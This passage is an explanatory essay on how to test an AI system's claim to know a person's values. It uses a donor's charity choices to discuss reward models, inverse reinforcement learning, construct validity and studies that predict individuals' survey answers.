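# How people can check an AI's claim to know their values

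## What is an AI claiming when it says it knows someone's values?

Many AI systems build a picture of what a particular person cares about. A chat assistant with a memory does this from months of conversation, a recommender system from clicks, and some research prototypes from screenshots of a person's working day. A system's value model is whatever it uses to represent what the person cares about. Language models can also turn a value model into an account, a description in words of the values they attribute to the person. People often find these accounts convincing. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 13 of the 20 people who texted a chatbot for about a month ended up believing that AI can understand human values. But a fluent account that fits everything the person has done can still be wrong.

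Suppose a donor named Ana gives every month to her neighbourhood food bank and has never answered the appeals she gets from overseas charities. Her AI assistant, which can see her email and bank statements, tells her that she values loyalty to her community. Another explanation is that she wants to see what her help achieves. She walks past the food bank every week and sees the shelves and the queue, and no overseas charity has ever offered her anything like that. Both explanations fit everything she has done, because every local cause she has supported also had results she could see.

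### Preferences and values

When Ana picks the food bank over an overseas appeal, she shows a preference, a choice of one thing over another. A value is something she holds important across situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the theory of values that many AI researchers borrow. Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share, including that they reach beyond specific actions and situations and that people use them as standards. The European Social Survey's notes on measuring values (2023) give honesty and obedience as examples. Either may matter to someone at work, at school, in sport or politics, and with family, friends or strangers.

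If Ana values loyalty to her community, that loyalty should also show in choices that involve no donation, such as whether she would leave the neighbourhood for a better flat. Her preference for the food bank doesn't imply anything about those choices, and it may not come from a value at all. Perhaps everybody on her street gives to the food bank, or perhaps her bank charges for foreign transfers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is informative about a value but only a proxy for it.

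Research on aligning AI with human values often fails to distinguish values from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 such papers and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a substitute for them. The first figure is rough, since two readers of the same paper agreed on that question only about three times in four, but the habit is plainly common. It matters because, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a choice between two answers does not show why the person preferred one, how strongly, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good.

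### The forms a value model takes

In the training of chat assistants the usual form is a reward model: a trained model that gives an outcome or answer a number meant to say how much people would prefer it. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the popularity of this set-up partly by the fact that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If option A has score a and option B has score b, the probability that the person picks A is

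P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose a reward model gives the food bank's letter a score of 2.0 and an overseas appeal a score of 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) about 1.65, and 7.39 divided by their sum, 9.04, is 0.82. The model therefore predicts that Ana would pick the food bank about 82 times in 100. Adding ten to both scores wouldn't change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them, 1.5. A score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, so it doesn't show whether Ana would rather have kept her money.

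Training applies the formula in reverse, adjusting the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If a donor picked the local letter in nine out of ten such pairs, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. In practice the model computes each score from features of the option, and this leads to Ana's problem. If one feature marks an appeal as local and another marks it as showing its results, the food bank has both and the overseas appeals have neither, so the gap between their scores is the sum of the two weights. A weight of 1.5 on "local" and 0 on "visible results" therefore predicts exactly the same choices as 0 and 1.5. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons can determine the weights only to the extent that the weights change the differences between scores.

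Most reward models also pool the choices of many annotators, so they represent something closer to a crowd's taste than to Ana's. A written profile is more personal. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), one language model read some of a person's ratings, for instance of toxic comments or moral dilemmas, and wrote a short description of the values behind them. A second model then used the description to predict the person's other ratings. The researchers scored each profile by how much it improved those predictions compared with knowing nothing about the person. On the four large datasets, profiles by the strongest writing model gave over 70% of the improvement that the raw ratings gave. They also predicted ratings better than demographic information did in four of the five datasets that recorded it, the exception being a survey of American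 political opinion. Ana could also read her profile and cross out a line.

A profile can start from a questionnaire instead. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses one with 57 short descriptions of people. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, and the ratings are averaged into a score for each of 19 values, relative to the respondent's own mean. The paper then uses these scores to adjust a model's advice.

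An assistant may also form a picture of its user that nobody wrote down. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, looked for one in three small open language models. They gave a model a conversation and then asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as their education or trust in AI. They then learned to compress the model's internal activity into 128 numbers, from which a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, could reproduce the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing those numbers switched the answers about the user 78% of the time, against 13% for random edits of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income from middle to low shifted the model's travel suggestions toward cheaper options.

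This is decent evidence that the picture exists and affects what the assistant does. It is much weaker evidence about values, since income and education are not values and the picture may be wrong about the user. Evidence from reading a model's internals alone is weaker still. In 2024 Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat-13B and recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) repeated this with a classifier that used only the wording of the users' own messages and no pretrained language model, and got 91–98%. The original accuracies therefore cannot show that the model holds a picture of its user, though it may well hold one.

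### Three claims in one sentence

When an AI says "I know your values", it can mean three things. The prediction claim is that its value model predicts the person's choices. The endorsement claim is that the person would accept the model's account as a description of herself. The motive claim is that the model contains the considerations that actually motivate her. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

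Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, use an imaginary "smart" pantry to illustrate the gap between predicting what people do and knowing what they want. The pantry observes what its owner eats, and its makers promise that it will learn her preferences and stock the kitchen to suit them. It might correctly predict that the crisps will be gone by Friday, even though the owner wishes nobody would buy them. Recommender systems have the same problem, according to the paper, because they are meant to identify preferences by predicting clicks, and people can click mindlessly.

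Endorsement and motive come apart too. Suppose that what moves Ana is neither loyalty nor visible results, but the fact that her neighbours volunteer at the food bank and notice who gives. The loyalty account would still predict her donations. She would probably endorse it, since it is a pleasant thing to hear about oneself. An account that mentioned the neighbours would be right about her motive, and she might reject it with some heat. (What she would endorse after more information or a month's thought is a further question.)

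Published studies test different claims, and readers have to check the method to see which. Sorensen and colleagues tested prediction. Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether the advice matched the questionnaire profile, and they say explicitly that predicting users' choices is not their goal. The most awkward case is *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which makes claims about people's motives but tests them by asking those people how accurate the claims are. Its system takes several days of screenshots, groups observations that seem related or in conflict, and infers motives from the groups. For example, it might conclude that someone's elaborate productivity tools are a reaction to piled-up work and do little to direct it. Nine participants rated the accuracy of such statements on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 1.30, compared with 1.72 for plainer statements about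 what the person does.

### Why the person is an awkward judge

Ana can help check the claim because she knows things that no record contains, such as the time she nearly gave to a clinic abroad and what stopped her. Her answers may be incomplete, though, because people can often recognise a value in a concrete situation without being able to state it or even recognise its name.

In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), a project on the values of Sri Lankan society, many respondents called "political freedom" not very important when the question used the term. They endorsed the idea more strongly when the question described a situation instead. The researchers took this to mean that respondents were familiar with the value but not the term. *LKValues* gives no figures for the pilot, but the pattern suggests that people who say a value word is unimportant to them may still hold the value.

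Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured something similar on a much larger scale, using 317 million real judgments, such as which papers won prizes and which stories readers voted for. They compared models that learned directly from the texts with models that could use only criteria somebody could put into words or code. The stated criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that could be learned in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in creative writing and peer review. The more weight a model put on stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost. These are the tastes of whole communities, so applying the result to one person's values is a guess. If it does carry over, even a good account of Ana's values would leave out something she could not put into words.

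An AI that finds words for her is therefore really helping. One participant told Zhao and colleagues about a statement on a familiar pattern in her life: "I don't think I've put into words quite as well as it did." But a person then has to judge such a statement in the AI's words, which can affect them before they judge it. Another participant read that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research, and began to wonder whether he had a problem. He ended up agreeing that there was a tension but rejecting the suggestion that it was bad for him, though someone less sure of himself might have accepted both.

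People can also agree to the same value word while meaning different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some of these people wanted sourced claims, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views. For Ana, "loyalty to your community" could mean loyalty to the people on her street, to the place, or to a routine she started ten years ago. If her assistant asked whether she values loyalty and whether she likes to see what her help achieves, she would quite likely say yes to both.

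### What the AI may do without asking

Checking an AI's account of someone's values matters most when the AI acts on that account. Zhao and colleagues built an agent, Dawn, that can read and change a user's files, online documents and calendar. For each task, Dawn retrieves the two most relevant inferred motives and proposes actions to suit them. People rated the proposals in the study, but it is easy to imagine an agent like this acting without anyone reviewing its proposals.

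Suppose Ana has her assistant give fifty euros a month to a food bank. To repeat last month's transfer, the assistant needs only the prediction claim, and if the prediction is wrong, she will see it on her next statement. To write to the local paper in her name about why she gives, it needs her endorsement, whatever her motives are. Now suppose the food bank closes. If she gave out of loyalty to her neighbourhood, the money should go to another local cause, perhaps a youth club that never reports how it uses donations. If she wants to see what her help achieves, a clinic abroad that sends photographs and figures every month may suit her better. Her past donations fit both motives, so until somebody finds evidence that favours one over the other, the assistant should ask her before it moves the money.

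## What would make the claim true, and can behaviour settle it?

Before anyone can check the claim that Ana values loyalty to her community, they need to know what would make it true. One candidate is what she actually chooses. Another is her considered self-report, meaning what she says about herself once she has thought about it. A third is what she would endorse on reflection, with more time and better information than she has now. An account can pass on one of these standards and fail on another. For Ana it might go like this:

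| Account | Her choices | Her considered self-report | Her view after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is loyal to her community | Fit | She accepts it | She drops it, having decided that people on her street have no stronger claim than anyone else |
| She wants her neighbours to see her give | Fit | She rejects it | She admits it is true and wishes it weren't |
| She wants to help whoever needs it most | Don't fit, since she ignores overseas appeals | She accepts it | She accepts it |

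If Ana's choices are the standard, she can never act against her values, because whatever she does counts as showing them. A smart pantry that keeps restocking the crisps makes this mistake. Using her self-report as the standard means she can't be wrong about herself. Reflection allows for both acting against her values and being wrong about them, but nobody can observe it directly, and philosophers dispute whether the wishes of an idealised Ana have any authority over the real one. Reflection is also ambiguous, because a person can come to accept an account as a description without approving of what it describes, as Ana does in the second row.

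People's reports of their own values can be inconsistent. In the study by Yun and colleagues, participants filled in a values questionnaire, and a language model inferred scores for the same values from their chats. The two sets of scores correlated moderately, at about 0.58. Participants then compared charts of the two sets without knowing which was which. Three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better, but a quarter preferred the model's chart to the one built from their own answers. The questionnaire can't be treated as the correct answer either, because, as *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for measuring values in language models, notes, such instruments infer people's priorities and do not observe them directly.

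We can check the prediction claim against Ana's choices and the endorsement claim against what she says. The motive claim is harder to check because her choices, self-reports and reflection are all evidence of what motivates her, but any of them can mislead.

### When there is no preference to find yet

The argument so far assumes that Ana has a preference before anyone asks about it. Experiments on decision making suggest that people often don't. Slovic (1995) reviews these experiments in *The Construction of Preference* and thinks they mostly support the view that people form their preferences when asked.

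The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic, one of which took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. When players had to choose, they split about evenly. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

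Choosing between bets and pricing them should reveal the same preference, but those players' choices and prices conflicted, so it is unclear which bet they preferred. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price, because both are amounts of money, and more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen objections and possible artefacts, but the reversals persisted despite their controls. Another experiment in Slovic's review, more relevant to values, asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer, and 41% chose the air but put a higher price on the computer.

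This has limits. Reversals eventually disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and Slovic applies the constructive view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Ana has given to the food bank every month for years, so she probably already has a preference for doing so. But she may have no preference between funding a youth club and a clinic abroad until somebody asks, and the wording of the question may then help determine which she prefers.

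This leaves a value model less to be right about, but it can still be right about how Ana would answer each version of the question and about whatever stays the same across versions. If she favours the clinic when she picks one cause, when she divides a sum between the causes, and again a month later, the wording is probably not producing the result. *Values and preferences*, a review of this research, points out that "constructed" may mean only that a preference changes with the context, and in that sense every preference is constructed. Ana might care more about visible results in a week when she has read about a charity scandal, but still care about them the rest of the year.

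If Ana's answers never settle, she has no settled preference, and an assistant that reports one has made it up. Lichtenstein, Slovic and a colleague recommended that designers of surveys on such questions act "not as archaeologists" but as architects, who openly help people build a view they can defend. An assistant could do the same for Ana, but it couldn't then cite the view it helped her build as evidence that it had known her values all along.

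### Testing what nobody can observe

Even a stable value can't be observed directly. Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and they usually respond by making the case that a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. The classic statement of this idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

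Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation of what it measures. Someone might say that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it could instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at such news. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt the students' thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition theory because that theory would lead one to expect such correlations. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that one could have substantial confidence in the anxiety interpretation, but they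 don't call it proved.

Successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour are stronger evidence than many predictions about similar behaviour, because a rival explanation is less likely to get all of them right. For Ana, another year of correct predictions about the food bank would add little. The loyalty account would gain more support if it also correctly predicted where she shops and whether she turns down a better flat across town.

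A good measure should also not track things it isn't meant to measure. To test this systematically, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommended measuring several traits by several methods and checking that two measures of the same trait agree better than two measures that share only a method. Many tests of their day failed this check. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but rated courtesy correlated only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The ratings probably reflected how much classmates liked a child more than how courteous the child was.

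AI value models can have the same fault. One participant in Yun and colleagues' study rated himself 5 out of 6 on wanting his country to be secure and stable, but the language model gave him 2. The researchers call this a value "inferred from silence" because the low score apparently reflected what he had not talked about. A tester could look for such errors by checking whether a value's score rises and falls with how often the topic comes up. Similarly, if one language model writes the account, makes up the test questions and interprets the answers, the results may agree because of the shared method.

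Suppose Ana's assistant predicts that she won't take the flat across town, and she does. The assistant could conclude that she isn't loyal after all, or that she is loyal to the people and not the place. Cronbach and Meehl allow the second conclusion only if new data then support it. Without that condition, a fluent system could explain away any failed prediction. They also hold that each inference from a test needs its own validation, so a profile with twelve statements about Ana needs evidence for each statement, or at least for a theory that connects them.

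A value model might come to deserve more trust than the person's own word, as Cronbach and Meehl describe happening with thermometers. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. They later trusted them over their own skin because different observers got the same readings, melting points came out nearly constant, and eventually physicists had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. Value models have so far managed parts of the first step. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes good prediction as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting what a model has inferred about people. It recommends testing whether an inferred component holds up in a fresh sample of data, carries over to new questions and adds anything to simple descriptions of the person.

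### Many rewards, one pattern of behaviour

Construct validity requires varied evidence. AI systems mostly have one kind, an enormous number of records of what people do. Identifiability is the question of whether any amount of such evidence could single out one value model among all those that fit it.

In machine learning, this problem is called inverse reinforcement learning. The system observes a person's policy, meaning what she does in each situation, and looks for a reward function under which no other policy would earn a higher total. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that a large set of reward functions usually qualifies. One of them gives zero to everything, because if nothing Ana does earns her any reward, no policy beats any other. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, design exams for robots using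 the set of rewards consistent with a policy, and they stress that the zero reward is in that set for every possible policy. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which is a sensible rule but does not come from the data.

Less silly alternatives exist too. Take any reward function r, where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s. Give each situation an arbitrary number Φ(s), and define a new reward:

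r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)]

Here s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what might happen, and β is how much a reward next month counts relative to one today. When rewards add up over time, the amount subtracted in one month cancels the amount added in the next. Only Φ of the starting situation is left, and it is the same for every plan, so the new reward ranks Ana's plans as the old one did. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no amount of behavioural data removes this ambiguity unless the researcher adds further structure.

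Economists ran into the same problem independently. They infer preferences from choices partly to predict what people will do under conditions that have never occurred. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily. The tax had hardly varied, so past data did not show directly what a cut would do. Researchers estimated car owners' preferences, then simulated the cut. Ana's assistant has a similar task when the food bank closes. Rawat and Rust find that economics and inverse reinforcement learning both narrow the set of candidate preferences by adding assumptions, though different ones.

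Better data can resolve some of the ambiguity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that comparisons between pairs of options determine differences in reward only for the kinds of options people compared. A few appeals from overseas charities that send photographs and figures might be enough to separate Ana's two possible motives. More generally, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that watching the same person in sufficiently different environments can recover the reward up to a constant. But their proof assumes that people make errors in a particular way, choosing better options more often according to a fixed formula.

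### A person who wants the opposite

Ana may not be good at getting what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns, her reward function R and her planner p. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

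For any reward function at all, some planner produces the observed behaviour, if only a planner that ignores the reward and does what Ana does. More worrying is a particular pair. For any planner p, define its negative, −p, as the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat the opposite one. A planner that picks the best option thus becomes one that picks the worst. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

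because the two minus signs cancel. A rational person who wants R and an anti-rational person who wants the reverse do the same thing in every situation.

Suppose the food bank is worth 1 to Ana and an overseas appeal 0. If she picks the higher number, she gives to the food bank. Now reverse her values, so that the food bank is worth −1 and the appeal still 0. If she also reliably picks the lower number, she gives to the food bank again. These are two of many pairs that fit:

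| What Ana wants | How she gets from wanting to doing | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To support her community | Picks the best option | Gives to the food bank |
| To harm her community | Picks the worst option | Gives to the food bank |
| Nothing | Gives to the food bank regardless | Gives to the food bank |
| To see results, wherever they are | Repeats what she did last month | Gives to the food bank |

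Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This observer would score perfectly on any test of prediction but still wouldn't know what the person wants.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second and third rows, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann test this by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits Ana contains enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour alone. The third row is little more than that program with "she wants nothing" added, so its length is close to the minimum. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so the two have almost the same length, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish Ana's values from their opposite.

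Preferring the simplest explanation may even favour the wrong answer. A realistic account of a person has to state how strong each of her biases is, and in which situations. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people has to include both figures, which makes it longer than "she wants nothing". Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last step as a conjecture, which they argue for but do not prove. The result about opposites is firmer, though it depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest, but they would already have to know the answer to choose that language.

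Habit is the realistic case. If Ana set up her monthly transfer ten years ago, the fourth row may be true. She might want results above all, and might have moved the money long ago if she had ever thought about it. Her assistant could test this by cancelling the transfer, with her permission, and seeing where she sends the next fifty euros. If she switches to a clinic abroad, habit looks like a good explanation of the old pattern. If she sets up the same transfer again, loyalty becomes more likely, but a strong enough habit would have had the same result. Both readings assume that what Ana does after an interruption reflects her values better than what she did before it, which most people would accept but no record of her behaviour shows.

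*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about people who misread what happens to them. Suppose Ana tries out two charities, whose updates contain good news 80% and 40% of the time. She recognises 90% of the good news but also mistakes half of the bad news for good. She therefore experiences good news 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 82% of the time from the first charity and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 66% of the time from the second. Now take a donor who reads every update correctly, and whose charities send good news 82% and 66% of the time. In the paper's model of how people learn from experience, this donor would make any given sequence of choices with exactly the same probability as Ana would, so someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two made them.

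An observer who can intervene may do better. Biechy and colleagues consider confirmation bias, where a person discounts bad news more heavily the surer she already is. If an option fails many times in a row, an unbiased person abandons it, while a person with this bias tends to stay. They show that a long enough run of failures can distinguish the two as reliably as one likes, if the person starts out confident enough. The test can fail when the way a person misreads evidence doesn't depend on what she believes. The observer must also specify in advance the form of the two candidates, biased and unbiased, that the test compares.

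### How people manage anyway

People infer one another's values all the time, and nobody who knows Ana thinks she is trying to ruin her neighbourhood and failing every month. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers too. When people agree about who is being irrational, they must therefore share assumptions they did not learn from observation. The two call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely.

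An AI system can also use such assumptions, and good ones help. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which modelling people's systematic errors gave better estimates of their rewards than assuming perfect rationality. But the usual assumption, that people's errors are random noise around their true preferences, leads to wrong estimates when people repeat the same kind of mistake. A model that assumes this would count ten years of Ana's transfers as 120 separate choices in favour of the food bank, though she may have decided only once.

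People disagree most about the cases that matter most. Almost anyone can rule out the possibility that Ana hates her neighbours, but her sister and her accountant might disagree about whether her transfer expresses loyalty or inertia. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another experiment, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

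Language models learn from human writing and have presumably absorbed many of these assumptions, but this may not be enough. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), researchers told models which of two values a user preferred and which value each option embodied. The models picked the option that matched the user's value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The models struggled when they had to infer the user's value from a pattern of choices.

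Another option is to look for evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, Bob is acting as if his were stronger still, and she calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe from his manner that he will. These goals are exact opposites in this situation, but calling fits both. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could tell which goal she had, because she would estimate her chances from the cards and call if they were above one half if she wanted the money, but estimate them from Bob's behaviour and call if they were below one half if she wanted him to win.

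This gain is the best argument for looking inside minds and models. But looking inside works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents Alice's chance of winning, which someone has to establish separately. Asking Alice has a similar weakness, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour and counts as testimony only if she knows her motive and is willing to say it.

It also helps that some ambiguities never affect a decision. Adding the same amount to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the best option the best. Rawat and Rust report that a Google Maps model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Other parameters might have fitted those trips equally well, but that doesn't matter to drivers who get better routes.

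How reassuring this is depends on what the AI will do. The arbitrary numbers Φ cancel only as long as each action leads to the same situations as before. If the food bank closes, Ana's actions will lead to different situations, and two reward functions that used to agree may favour different actions. Confusing R with −R is never harmless, because an assistant that pursued the wrong one for Ana would do her as much harm as it could. An assistant that copied her behaviour would avoid that harm, but it would also copy her habits and could never help her do better than she already does.

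### Every check borrows an assumption

Behaviour alone cannot settle what Ana values. Each way of checking an account relies on an assumption that the data did not supply. Treating her choices as the standard assumes that she mostly acts on her values. Asking her assumes that she knows them and answers frankly. Interrupting her routine assumes that a fresh choice reflects her values better than an old one, and reading a model's internals assumes that researchers have labelled the parts correctly.

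These assumptions are often reasonable, but two tests that rely on the same assumption can both be wrong for the same reason, so they aren't fully independent evidence even if they look different. For example, predictions of Ana's next twelve transfers and her next twelve supermarket trips may both succeed because she acts out of habit. Asking her to divide an unexpected thousand euros among five charities she has never supported relies much less on habit, though more on how the question presents the charities. If the loyalty account passes both kinds of test, it would be wrong only if habit and presentation had each happened to produce the results it predicted.

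An assistant can also state the assumption behind its account. Telling Ana only that she is loyal to her community encourages her to agree without checking. The assistant could instead say, "You are loyal to your community, if your monthly transfer is still something you decide." Ana can check that condition, because she may well remember that she hasn't thought about the transfer since the day she set it up.

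## How much does predicting a person's unseen choices show?

Of the three claims, the prediction claim is the easiest to test. If an assistant knows what Ana values, it should be able to predict choices of hers that it hasn't seen. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, with results ranging from impressive to almost nothing. Much of the variation comes from how they chose the questions and what they compared the scores with.

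### How the test works

Suppose Ana has answered 100 questions, each asking which of two charities she would support. A tester picks 20 of her answers at random and hides them. The assistant builds its value model from the other 80, then commits to a prediction for each hidden answer. This test, called held-out prediction, uses hidden answers because a flexible model can reproduce all the choices it was built from without learning anything that helps predict new ones. Fixing the predictions in advance stops anyone from trying ten versions of the model and reporting only the one that scored best by luck.

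Say the assistant gets 14 of the 20 right, or 70%. To judge that score, the tester needs two more numbers. One is the baseline, the score reached without knowing Ana, for instance by predicting what most people of her age and income would choose. Suppose that gives 60%. The other is her retest consistency, meaning how often she gives the same answer when someone asks her again two weeks later. Suppose that is 80%. Treating it as the ceiling, the share of the gap closed is

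(model − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 50%

By this measure, the assistant has learned half of what there was to learn about Ana in particular.

A person's own consistency is only a loose ceiling on how accurately a model can predict their choices. Suppose Ana picks the local charity 80% of the time and, on a whim, the other one 20% of the time. Her answers on two occasions then agree only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, but a model that always predicts the local charity is right 80% of the time. A model can therefore exceed the ceiling without anything having gone wrong. Retests can also set the ceiling too high, since Ana may remember her earlier answer and repeat it.

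The right baseline depends on which choices the AI predicts. The rule "same as last month" almost always predicts Ana's monthly transfer to the food bank correctly, so an assistant that also predicts it hasn't shown that it knows anything about her values.

Twenty questions are also far too few. At 70% correct, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way, and the baseline falls well within that range. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 320 questions. Published studies avoid this problem by averaging over many people, so they can show that a method works on average, but not that its model of Ana is right.

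### What a two-hour interview adds

The best-known study of this kind is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model what they knew about a person and told it to answer as that person would. In the 2026 revision, the model was Claude Opus 5.5.

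To keep the answers out of the model's input, Park and colleagues withheld the survey questions they were testing and dropped questions that overlapped too much with the interview or other survey questions. They registered their measures and core analyses in advance, but not the versions that used survey answers as input. They counted the model's answer as correct only if it matched the person's exactly. The last column below shows the gap formula applied to their results.

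| What the prediction used | Accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0% (the baseline) |
| Interview | 69.4% | 47% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 47% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 65% |
| Interview and survey answers, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 77% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% (the ceiling) |

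Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3%, so knowing details such as someone's age, race and politics added only about one point. The interviews added nine more points, which is good evidence that the model learned something about individuals.

Many reports of such studies give only a normalised accuracy, the model's accuracy divided by the person's retest consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites normalised accuracies of 0.86 for interviews and survey answers together and 0.74 for demographics, from an earlier version of the interview study. Since a model that knew only demographics already scored 0.74, the interviews and survey answers closed (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 46%, of the gap between that score and 1. That share rose to 65% in the revision, which suggests that newer models make better use of the same information,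 though the revision may have changed more than the model.

Interviews and survey answers helped predict scores on a personality questionnaire, but not what people did in economic games with real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. The average error in the games was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data, compared with 0.21 for people's own retests. This is the more worrying result if an assistant is going to move Ana's fifty euros, because the games test what people do with money rather than the opinions they report.

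### New questions for the same people

For *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions on topics including their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The researchers held back the answers to 88 questions, mostly from classic experiments on biases in judgment, plus a set of shopping decisions. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each person's remaining answers and had it answer the 88 questions as that person. Researchers call this kind of simulation a digital twin.

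The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 81.7% for people's retests and 59.2% for random guessing. This scoring is more generous than exact matching because a near miss on a scaled question earns most of the credit. For example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 83%. This also explains the high score for random guessing. The twins' score was 56% of the way from random guessing to the retests, but random guessing is a poor baseline because it ignores how people usually answer. The study did not compare the twins with predictions based on demographics.

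In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same sample to take part in 19 new studies. The 164 preregistered outcomes included attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. Each twin now ran on GPT-4.1 and had the person's answers to the earlier questions.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
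|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

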